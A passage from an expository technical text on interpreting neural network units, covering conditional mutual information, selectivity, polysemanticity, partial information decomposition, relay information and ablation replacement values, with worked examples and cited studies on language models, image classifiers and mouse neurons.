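A unit that tracked sentiment perfectly would pass this test. Within each group, 80% of the reviews have one sentiment and 20% the other, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The unit removes all of it, so its score falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits when exclamation marks are held fixed. Conditional information can also be higher than the ordinary score, when the two factors together provide information that neither provides alone.

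The test needs reviews in which exclamation marks and sentiment disagree. If they agreed 99% of the time, the perfect sentiment unit would keep only 0.081 bits, and the researcher would have ten reviews out of the thousand to tell the two units apart. At 100% agreement, no calculation could separate the units, and the researcher would have to find or write reviews that broke the pattern. The researcher also has to think of exclamation marks as a possible factor, because they can't be held fixed unless they are measured.

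Neuroscientists often face correlated factors because an animal's behaviours go together. A running mouse is also moving fast, so a neuron that responds to running may seem to respond to speed. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) developed a method to deal with this. They recorded neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while 16 mice explored a box containing four objects. They used the Gaussian copula estimator to score each neuron against 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction and contact with each object. To estimate chance levels, they shifted the record of behaviour in time relative to the neural recording, which preserves the slow changes in both. Preserving these changes mattered because, in simulations, only 6–13% of detections were correct when tests treated successive moments as independent.

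About a quarter of the neurons carried information about at least one variable, and 1,480 appeared to carry information about two or more. A neuron recorded in several sessions counts once for each. For a neuron linked to two related variables X and Y, INTENSE calculates the fraction of its information about X that remains once Y is fixed, I(T;X|Y) / I(T;X), and does the same for Y. If the two variables carry overlapping information and only one fraction is below 0.1, INTENSE drops the variable with that fraction. For the exclamation-mark unit, the fraction is 0 for sentiment and 0.72 for exclamation marks, so the rule would correctly drop sentiment.

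After this process, 868 neurons still had more than one variable, a drop of 41%. Conditional information accounts for little of that drop, which came mostly from rules the researchers had fixed in advance, using earlier analyses of their behavioural data. Under one rule, any neuron linked to both running and speed counted as a running neuron. Another test compared where in the box a neuron was active with the boundaries of each zone. Only 260 pairs of related variables were left for the conditional test, and in 92.7% of them the neuron kept both. Pospelov and colleagues also simulated neurons that each responded to one variable, and the method wrongly left 4.5% of these with two or more. Among the real selective neurons, 11.2% had two or more, so errors could explain a sizeable minority of the remaining cases but not all.

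### The search in TabPFN

Knauer and Rodner wanted units that were both informative and selective when they searched TabPFN in January 2026. For each unit and diagnosis, they converted p, the fraction of the 2,304 units scoring at least as high, to a *surprisal*, −ln p. The top unit for a diagnosis gets 7.74 and a unit in the middle of the ranking gets 0.69. They defined a unit's selectivity for a diagnosis as that diagnosis's share of the total:

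selectivity = surprisal for this diagnosis / sum of surprisals for all listed diagnoses

To judge what could arise by chance, they assumed that no unit favours any diagnosis. Each p is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the surprisals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. With C diagnoses, the chance that one of them gets a share of at least s is

(1 − s)^(C − 1)

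A selectivity of 0.5 therefore has a p-value of 0.002 when there are ten diagnoses but 0.25 when there are three. The formula treats diagnoses as independent. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that this ignores the hierarchy of medical codes, in which one diagnosis can be a special case of another.

Most units were neither informative nor selective for any diagnosis. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity:

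| Prediction | Diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | No |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | No |

No unit in the study had a selectivity above 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had not found a grandmother cell. The unit in the last row has the highest possible surprisal but does not qualify as one because it also ranks highly for other diagnoses.

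Correlated factors remain a concern even for the two significant pairs. Among patients with a transport accident, the second-row unit's activation was most closely related to recent hospital stays, oxygen levels and the urgency score given on arrival. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the unit may combine signs of a chest injury. It might equally track urgency in general, and they did not test whether its link to accidents remains when urgency is held fixed. They also didn't remove any units.

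A selectivity of this kind also depends on which factors are on the list. In their later study, Knauer and colleagues replaced surprisal with mutual information scaled to run from 0 to 1. By that formula, the exclamation-mark unit has a selectivity of 1.0 for sentiment if it carries no information about the other factors on the list. Adding exclamation marks to the list reduces this to 0.278/(0.278 + 1), or 0.22. The length of the list matters too. The significant pairs in the later study fell into two groups, with high selectivity for the 24 broad categories of diagnosis and low selectivity for the several hundred narrower ones. Knauer and colleagues attribute the gap to the formula.

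### Polysemantic units

Many units respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two from ResNet50, an image classifier. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The usual explanation for such *polysemantic* units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so some units must represent several.

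The mathematics also does little to tie one feature to one unit. One can mix the outputs of a purely linear layer and reverse the mixing in the next layer without changing what the network does. The rule each unit applies to its own sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, removes this freedom. This makes features more likely to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it.

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on how finely one divides the features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the feature is "mammal" and two if the features are species. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a demanding standard for saying a unit stands for "blue". The unit must be strongly active whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing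 its activation must shift the model's output towards or away from blue things.

Sparse probing gave early evidence of how common each kind of unit was in language models. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. They found units that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text or US patent documents. One unit was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use the same word.

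In the smallest model, fixing one of these context units at zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left the error in other contexts nearly unchanged. In the largest model, it raised the error by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 44 times as many units, so the effect of a single unit shrank roughly in proportion.

Even these units had exceptions. The French unit also responded to French names in other languages, and many of the code units stopped responding inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues thought the units probably did have a single meaning, but said this would be extremely hard to prove because a unit might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

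The researchers' search for compound words shows that a small sample can mislead. They looked for units that respond to phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations, and found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, these units also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One unit in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to many other word sequences. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those examples would have mistaken it for a German unit.

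Probes are also sensitive to the choice of negative examples. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, the best unit may respond to people's names in general, while a dataset of only names may favour a unit that responds to anything political. One unit had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score. Units that had appeared to recognise athletes from particular sports responded to those sports in general, except the hockey unit, which appeared to respond to topics related to Canada.

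Larger models needed fewer units per feature on average, but this varied by feature. Some facts and contexts had a dedicated unit only in the larger models. Features for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size. Some of the simplest text features took fewer units in the smallest models, perhaps because a larger model can split a broad feature into narrower ones. Where a small model has one unit for capital letters, a larger one might have separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

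All seven models were small even by 2023 standards, but the method is still in use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies it to units in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models across 113 classification tasks. It ranks units by how much their mean activation differs between the two classes, then trains probes on the top 1 to 32 units.

### One word with two meanings

Some units that look polysemantic may only be detecting a word. For example, a unit that is active for both the lender and riverside senses of "bank" may be responding to the word itself rather than combining two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these explanations by comparing pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. They used 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

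In every model, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average similarity was 0.117 in the first case and 0.076 in the second. Ait Hou and Hwa then looked in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for the units that responded most reliably and specifically to each word. Of these, 67.3% were "sense-blind", meaning that their activation barely differed between the word's two meanings, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them. In terms of conditional mutual information, a sense-blind unit provides almost no information about the meaning once the word is fixed.

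They also removed groups of 142 units from GPT-2 by replacing the units' activations with an average value, then tested the model on sentences containing one of 53 words that each have two meanings. The table shows how much each removal changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the sentences for each meaning.

| Units removed | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
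|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the units selective for meaning B clearly damaged the model's handling of that meaning but not of the other. The result for meaning A is weaker, since removing random units changed perplexity slightly more, though in the opposite direction. The difference was clearer in a separate test of whether the model favoured words that fit the intended meaning. Accuracy was 73% before any removal and fell by 8 percentage points without the sense-selective units, but by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective units changed the output distribution three to five times as much as removing the comparison groups, but in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters it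 changed the distribution only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

Word identity explains only some polysemantic units. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word identity in GPT-2, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the units flagged as polysemantic no longer qualified. They call this estimate conservative because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. Word identity also can't explain a unit like the one that responded to both "prime factors" and "Schönhe", which share no word.

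## Information shared among units

A researcher who scores units one at a time can misjudge where a layer keeps its information. If two units carry the same information, their scores count it twice. If information is available only from a combination of units, it may not show up in any single unit's score.

### Copies and combinations

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and two units are both on for every positive review and off for every negative one. Each unit has 1 bit of mutual information with sentiment, so they tie for first in the ranking. The pair together also has 1 bit, because the first activation already determines the sentiment and the second adds no information.

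Suppose every review is one of four equally common phrases. One unit is on when the phrase contains "good", and another is on when it contains "not".

| Review | "Good" unit | "Not" unit | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | on | off | positive |
| not good | on | on | negative |
| bad | off | off | negative |
| not bad | off | on | positive |

A review is positive when exactly one of the two units is on, a relationship that logicians call *exclusive or*. The "good" unit is on for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it scores 0 bits, and so does the "not" unit. Together they determine the sentiment, so the pair scores 1 bit. The chain rule for mutual information covers both cases:

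I(T₁,T₂;Y) = I(T₁;Y) + I(T₂;Y|T₁)

For the copies this is 1 + 0, and for the exclusive-or pair it is 0 + 1.

Amjad and colleagues use both cases to show how single-unit scores can mislead. Ranking units by these scores would put the copies at the top and the exclusive-or pair at the bottom, among the units that have nothing to do with sentiment. A linear probe on both units of the exclusive-or pair would not find the relationship either, since no weighted sum separates "good" and "not bad" from the other two phrases. Scoring every pair would find it, but a layer of 3,072 units has 4.7 million pairs. If the factor depended on three units in the same way, every pair would also score 0.

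The problem also arises when the data are less balanced, as real data usually are. Suppose only one review in ten contains "not", and it appears equally often with "good" and "bad". The "good" unit now matches the sentiment 90% of the time and scores 0.531 bits. The "not" unit still scores 0, because it is on equally often for positive and negative reviews. Yet the two units together score the full 1 bit.

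### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to keep track of these overlaps and combinations, known as *partial information decomposition*. For two units, it splits their information about a factor into four parts. Each unit may have *unique* information that the other lacks. *Redundant* information is available from either unit, and *synergistic* information only from both together. The parts have to add up to the ordinary scores:

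I(T₁;Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(T₂;Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

In the examples so far, these equations leave only one answer if no part can be negative:

| Pair of units | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| "Good" and "not", both common | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Good" and a rare "not" | 0.531 bits ("good") | 0 | 0.469 bits |

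Subtracting the two single scores from the pair's score gives synergy minus redundancy, a difference that researchers could already compute before 2010. But synergy and redundancy can cancel out. The difference is zero for four units that hold one copied bit and one exclusive-or bit, just as it is for four unrelated units. The decomposition is meant to separate the two amounts.

Doing so takes an extra assumption, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Williams and Beer supplied a definition of redundancy, I_min. For each class y, it uses D(y), the information that a unit provides about that class, which is the same quantity that Kullback-Leibler selectivity is based on. It takes the smaller of the two units' values and averages over the classes:

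I_min = Σ p(y) · min( D₁(y), D₂(y) )

One of their examples has three equally common outcomes, such as positive, negative and neutral reviews. One unit is on only for positive reviews and another only for negative ones. Each unit has 0.918 bits of mutual information with the class, and the pair has 1.585 bits. For a positive review, the first unit identifies the class, which provides 1.585 bits. The second unit is off, which rules out only the negative class and provides 0.585 bits. The minimum across the two units is 0.585 bits for every class, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each unit then has 0.333 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.333 bits are synergistic, since identifying a neutral review requires both units.

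### The dispute over redundancy

*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that I_min does not fully capture the concept of redundancy. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a factor made of two independent bits, each copied by one unit. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of review: good film, bad film, good book and bad book. One unit is on for good reviews and the other for films. Each unit narrows four possibilities down to two, so D(y) is 1 bit for both units and every class. I_min therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. But one unit indicates quality and the other the medium, and neither activation helps predict the other. I_min counts this as redundancy because it compares only how much information the units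 provide about each class, not whether they provide the same information.

The 2012 proposal requires that in such cases the redundancy equal the mutual information between the two units, which here is zero. Some researchers do not accept this rule, and count it as shared information when both units rule out the same possibility. For a good film, the quality unit rules out the bad film and the bad book, and the medium unit rules out both books, so both rule out the bad book. A measure based on such shared exclusions gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, because removing one of four possibilities raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy of these two units is therefore 1, 0 or 0.415 bits, depending on the definition.

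*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can meet Williams and Beer's basic requirements, obey the 2012 rule and keep every part nonnegative. Adding a third unit, on for good films and bad books, shows why. Each of the three units has 1 bit, and any two are independent, so under the rule no two share any information. Their separate contributions then add up to 3 bits, but the factor has only 2 bits of entropy, so some other part has to be negative. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best.

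Many applications use an even simpler rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two units' scores. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it standard for normally distributed quantities but warn that it may not suit others, for which it still gives an upper limit on redundancy. Under this rule, the lower-scoring unit never has any unique information, and neither unit has any if their scores are equal, even if one is about quality and the other about the medium. A finding that units are "redundant" therefore means little unless readers know which definition of redundancy was used.

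Another obstacle is that the number of parts grows rapidly with the number of units. Even three units require a part for the information available either from the first unit alone or from the other two combined. There are 18 parts for three units, 7,579 for five and over 7.8 million for six.

### Why scores rise from layer to layer

Processing can't add information, so the information a whole layer of a simple feed-forward network holds about the class can only stay the same or fall with depth. This is called the *data processing inequality*. Scores for single units can still rise with depth.

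For the four phrases, suppose the first layer contains the "good" and "not" units. The second layer has two units, both of which replace negative results with zero. One subtracts "not" from "good", so it is on only for the phrase "good". The other subtracts "good" from "not", so it is on only for "not bad". Each of the third layer's two units adds up the second layer's activations, so both are on for every positive review.

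| Layer | On for | Score of each unit | Score of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phrases with "good"; phrases with "not" | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | "good"; "not bad" | 0.311 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | both positive phrases (two copies) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Each layer has the same information about sentiment, held first in a combination of units, then in single units, and finally in two copies. A researcher who compared single-unit scores across this network would conclude that sentiment first appears in the second layer, although the first layer already determines it.

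Amjad and colleagues found a similar rise in networks trained to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Units in the second layer generally had higher mutual information with the class than units in the first. The pattern was less clear in a larger network for classifying small colour photographs, perhaps because many units in the middle layers were inactive or uninformative.

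They take the rise as a sign that deeper layers are more redundant. A rise alone doesn't prove this, since a unit that computed the exclusive or of two others would also score higher than either of them. The sum of the units' scores is better evidence. Ten classes have at most 3.32 bits of entropy, so if 100 units average more than 0.033 bits each, their scores add up to more than that limit, and some of the information must be redundant. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing scores between layers at all.

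### Measuring whole layers

The information in a whole layer is harder to measure than the information in a single unit. A layer whose activations have unlimited precision identifies nearly every input, so it holds all the information about the label however badly the network performs. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out this problem in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, and they avoided it by training networks whose units could output only four or eight values.

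Ehrlich and colleagues then measured how many units one has to read together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. This average is 1 if single units provide all the information. It should be 2 for an exclusive-or pair, but their measure, which defines redundancy through shared exclusions, gives 1.89 for two units with eight levels each. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of five units, the average fell during training and from one layer to the next. Layers of five were the largest they could decompose in full. They caution against studying a larger layer through a random sample of its units, because information that seems to require two sampled units may be available from a single unit outside the sample.

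Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found two averages that don't depend on how one defines redundancy. The *degree of redundancy* is the number of single units that can each supply a typical piece of the information. The *degree of vulnerability* is the number of units that the piece can't do without. For n units,

r = Σ I(Tᵢ;Y) / I(T₁,…,Tₙ;Y)

v = Σ I(Tᵢ;Y | all other units) / I(T₁,…,Tₙ;Y)

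In the small network above, r rises from 0 to 0.62 to 2 over the three layers, while v falls from 2 to 1.38 to 0. The number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of units. Gutknecht and colleagues applied the method to layers with up to 2,048 units.

They also trained digit classifiers much like those of Ehrlich and colleagues. In all ten training runs, the first of three equal-sized layers ended up with less redundancy than the two deeper ones, although the order of those two varied. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer. This changes how to read the 2022 result, because the measure of Ehrlich and colleagues gives 1 whether information available from a single unit is in that unit alone or in several. High r and low v suggest that several units each carry the information, so these networks made the digit easy to read from single units but did not confine it to any one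 of them.

Opposite arrangements can still cancel out in the averages. Four units that hold one exclusive-or bit and one copied bit have r = 1 and v = 1, the same values as when each piece of information is in exactly one unit.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because N on/off neurons have 2ᴺ possible firing patterns. Li and colleagues avoided counting these patterns by assuming that neurons respond independently of each other once the stimulus is fixed, so they needed only each neuron's probability of firing for each stimulus. For 32 striped images shown to a mouse, they estimated that 63 randomly chosen neurons in the visual cortex halve the uncertainty about which image the mouse is seeing, and that 613 nearly eliminate it.

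However, this assumption excludes the cases discussed here. Given the sentiment, the "good" and "not" units are perfectly correlated, and a model that treats them as independent would estimate 0 bits for the pair instead of 1. The model would also overestimate the information in copies. If a unit that is right 90% of the time has an exact duplicate, the pair still has 0.531 bits, but the model would treat the duplicate as independent evidence and estimate 0.742. Li and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the correlations it predicts with the measured ones. It predicted the correlations well for the striped patterns but missed strong correlations between cells in a salamander's retina.

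### Synergy in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of the decomposition to language models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of these models, they studied attention heads, which move information between tokens. They recorded the size of each head's output at every token of a 100-token response, then estimated the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads. Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic relationships, while those in early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

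One experiment tested whether synergy mattered for performance by adding random noise to the weights of a quarter of the models' heads and measuring accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones. This fits the idea that redundant information survives damage. But the synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

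The study measured the information that pairs of heads carry about their own later activity, not about a labelled factor, so a synergistic pair need not carry information about anything like sentiment or grammatical number. Because the study examined only pairs, it could not detect information that requires three or more heads.

Other researchers have made the decomposition part of training. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) uses redundancy as a learning goal for single neurons in networks that store and recall patterns.

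### Relay information

Units can carry a factor that the network doesn't use, so Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, included the output in their measure. They studied classifiers of handwritten digits with one hidden layer. Let Y be the digit in the image and Ŷ the network's answer, and divide the hidden units into a chosen set S and the remaining units R. The *relay information* of S is the information that the digit, the answer and S have in common, given R:

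I(Y;Ŷ;S|R) = I(Y;Ŷ|R) − I(Y;Ŷ|S,R)

The first term on the right is how much information the answer adds about the digit when the activations in R are already known. The second is how much it adds when all the hidden activations are known, which is zero if the activations are exact, because they determine the answer. Relay information is therefore the part of the link between digit and answer that the units in R do not account for.

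The measure includes the output, but it relies on recorded activations and not on an intervention. In the toy film-review network where B is an idle copy of A and only A affects the output, the relay information of A is zero because the answer can already be predicted from B's activation. A low value can therefore mean that a unit does nothing or that it has a duplicate.

With 20 hidden units, finding the most important set by brute force means testing all 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) possible sets. Hintze and Adami instead used a *greedy* algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with all the units in S. It tries removing each in turn, calculates how much information the others relay, and permanently moves to R the unit whose removal loses the least information. It then repeats this with the remaining units. For 20 units, this takes 210 calculations.

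When two sets of units hold the same information, the algorithm can miss one of them. Hintze and Adami describe a layer of ten units in which three units together relay all the information, two others together hold the same information, and the remaining five do nothing. The algorithm correctly discards the five idle units. Removing any one of the other five then loses no information, because either the trio or the pair is still intact. Once the algorithm arbitrarily removes a member of one group, it has to keep all of the other, and a researcher who saw only the final set would not know that another existed. Following every branch at each tie would reveal both sets, but Hintze and Adami did not try this because it would take much longer and they expected redundant sets to be uncommon.

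### A network with known relays

To test the method, Hintze and Adami built a control network in which they knew what each hidden unit was for. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognise a different digit. They then combined them into one network with 20 hidden units, set all connections between the parts to zero, and did no further training. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden units on all ten digits at once. To calculate the entropies, they sorted each unit's activations into two groups.

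Twenty on/off units have over a million possible patterns, far more than the 60,000 training images could sample. But the measured entropy of the hidden layer was only 3.32 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common patterns, so Hintze and Adami concluded that they had enough data.

Each unit received two scores. *Essentiality* is the information lost when only that unit is removed from the full set. *Importance* is the total information lost by the time the greedy algorithm has removed the unit. Importance uses a running total to account for synergy. When the last few units are informative only in combination, removing the first of them destroys all the remaining information, so the others would appear worthless if each were scored only on the loss from its own removal.

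In the control network, both scores identified the pair of units that served each digit. One exception was unit 16, which had high importance for the digit 1 but no essentiality. This can happen partly because importance is a running total, so the score of a unit that the algorithm removes late includes all the earlier losses, even if removing that unit causes no further loss. Hintze and Adami note that units trained for one digit may also respond to another that looks similar, such as 1 and 7. Such mismatches were common in the ordinary network, where many units that relayed information were not essential. This suggests that redundancy was widespread after all.

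They then fixed sets of units at zero and measured the damage to the network's performance. Larger sets tend both to relay more information and to cause more damage, so they included set size in the analysis. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the control network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. They attribute the weaker result to information being spread over more units. The method works when each digit has its own units, as in the control network, but researchers usually face networks more like the ordinary one.

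An exhaustive search of the 20 units took about 24 hours on a desktop computer, while the greedy algorithm took 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of sets relayed more information than the ones the greedy algorithm found, though that could still be more than 9,000 sets. Each extra unit doubles the exhaustive search time, so 30 units would take nearly three years. Hintze and Adami estimate that the greedy algorithm could handle 1,000 units in a day.

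### Information that only one unit holds

Gutknecht and colleagues tested a similar idea on single units. A unit's contribution to the degree of vulnerability is the information about the digit that would be missing if one could read every unit in the layer except that one. They calculated this contribution for 150 units from their ten digit classifiers, then fixed each unit at zero in turn and measured the drop in accuracy.

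Ablating units with more irreplaceable information generally caused more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across all three layers (1 would mean identical rankings). Within single layers, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Simpler indicators, such as the size of a unit's weights, mostly failed to predict the damage.

They also trained networks while silencing a random unit of one layer at every step. This reduced that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold without harming the network's accuracy. Losing a single unit from such a layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks.

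Removing a unit can hurt the network's performance even when the other units carry the same information about the digit. An ideal decoder could still recover the digit from those units, but the next layer's weights are fixed, and training may never have adapted them to use the redundant information.

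## Removing a unit

To ablate a unit, a researcher runs the trained network as usual but overwrites the unit's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Later units compute their activations from the altered layer, with the same weights as before and no further training. The researcher then compares the outputs with those of the intact network on the same examples. If P measures how badly a network performs, the effect of the ablation is

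Δ = P(network with the unit ablated) − P(intact network)

The size of Δ depends on the replacement value, how many units the researcher removes together, and the measure of performance. Any of these choices can make a useless unit look essential or hide the effect of a useful one.

### Replacement values

The simplest replacement for a unit's activation is zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset, and resampling uses its activation on another input chosen at random. Peak ablation uses the unit's most common value, and optimal ablation uses whichever constant reduces the model's performance least.

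Suppose a unit outputs 3 for every review. Its entropy is zero, so it carries no information about sentiment or anything else. Its outgoing weight is 2, and the next unit has a bias of −5, a fixed number added to its sum. The next unit also receives a sentiment signal from elsewhere, which is 0 for negative reviews and 2 for positive ones. Its sum is therefore 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 for negative reviews and 3 for positive ones. If a researcher sets the constant unit to zero, these sums become −5 and −3, and the next unit is off for every review. The network loses the sentiment signal, although the ablated unit carried none of it. Setting the constant unit to its average, 3, leaves the sums unchanged.

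Replacing a unit's output with its average can also mislead. Suppose a second unit outputs 5 for one review in five and 0 for the rest, and the next unit turns on whenever this output exceeds 0.5. The average is 1, a value the second unit never outputs, and using it as the replacement turns the next unit on for every review. The table shows how often each replacement leaves the next unit wrongly on or off.

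| Replacement | Unit that always outputs 3 | Unit that outputs 5 for one review in five |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 20% |
| Average | 0% | 80% |
| Value from another input | 0% | 32% |
| Most common value | 0% | 20% |
| Best constant | 0% | 20% |

Hintze and Adami describe a similar problem with units whose activations lie between −1 and 1. If a unit always outputs 1, fixing it at 1 makes it look useless, while fixing it at −1 may make it look important. They chose to fix units at zero because this comes closest to deleting them from the network.

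### Zero and the average in real networks

Morcos and colleagues compared setting a feature map's output to zero with setting it to its average, in networks that classify small colour photographs. As they removed more and more feature maps, using the average did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. One likely reason is that their units replace negative sums with zero, so they often output exactly zero, like the second unit in the table, and may rarely output their average.

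Some language models show the opposite pattern. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues examined LLaMA2-7B's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model passes from layer to layer. For a short sentence, one hidden state contained about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were enormous. The largest was around 2,000, and the median size was 0.2. The enormous ones appeared in two fixed positions in the list, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values barely varied with the text.

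Setting these four activations to zero in one early layer made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. So these activations work like the constant unit in the example, because the model depends on their fixed values rather than on information about the text.

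The average used to replace an activation has to come from the right tokens. A unit that outputs 2,500 at the first token and about zero at the other 4,095 has an overall average of 0.6, so replacing its first activation with that average is almost the same as setting it to zero. Sun and colleagues averaged only the enormous activations.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, with separate averages for the first token and later ones. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

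| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting a unit's activation to zero was catastrophic in some models and harmless in others, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which. A researcher who uses zero in a new model therefore has to compare the results with those from another value.

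### Four methods compared

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), compared replacing a unit's activation with zero, its average, a resampled value or its most common value. To find the most common value, they sorted each unit's activations into narrow bins and took the middle of the fullest one. They studied units in the attention layers of three language models and an image classifier, removing a random tenth at a time until none remained. This table gives accuracy after half the units were removed, averaged over three random selections. For resampling, it shows the best of up to three variants.

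| Replacement | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

The first three replacements gave similar results, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between selections. This is expected, because most of these units have activations spread evenly around zero, so their average and most common value are also near zero. The choice of replacement matters mainly for the minority of units whose activations are centred elsewhere.

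Resampling did much worse, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, computer-generated text or random pixels. Activations from ordinary text or photographs might have lowered accuracy less. The ranking of the methods also changed when only a tenth of the units were left. In RoBERTa, setting the removed units to their most common value then gave 6.4% accuracy, while setting them to zero gave 11.2%.

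Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation does harm both by removing whatever information the unit supplied and by adding noise, because it pushes later activations away from their usual values. Only the noise depends on which constant the researcher substitutes for the unit's activation.

### The least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes a similar distinction between *deletion*, the loss of information about the input, and *spoofing*, which happens when the replacement value itself gives the later layers misleading information. Those layers may process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A test of whether the network uses a unit's information should measure only deletion.

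Their solution is to search for the constant a* that keeps the ablated network's outputs as close as possible to those of the intact one:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output for input x, M(x, a) is the output with the activation fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, without changing the network's weights.

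No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average of the damage done by each possible value, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. In the earlier table, the 32% for resampling is four fifths of the 20% for a value of 0 plus one fifth of the 80% for a value of 5. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore be spoofing.

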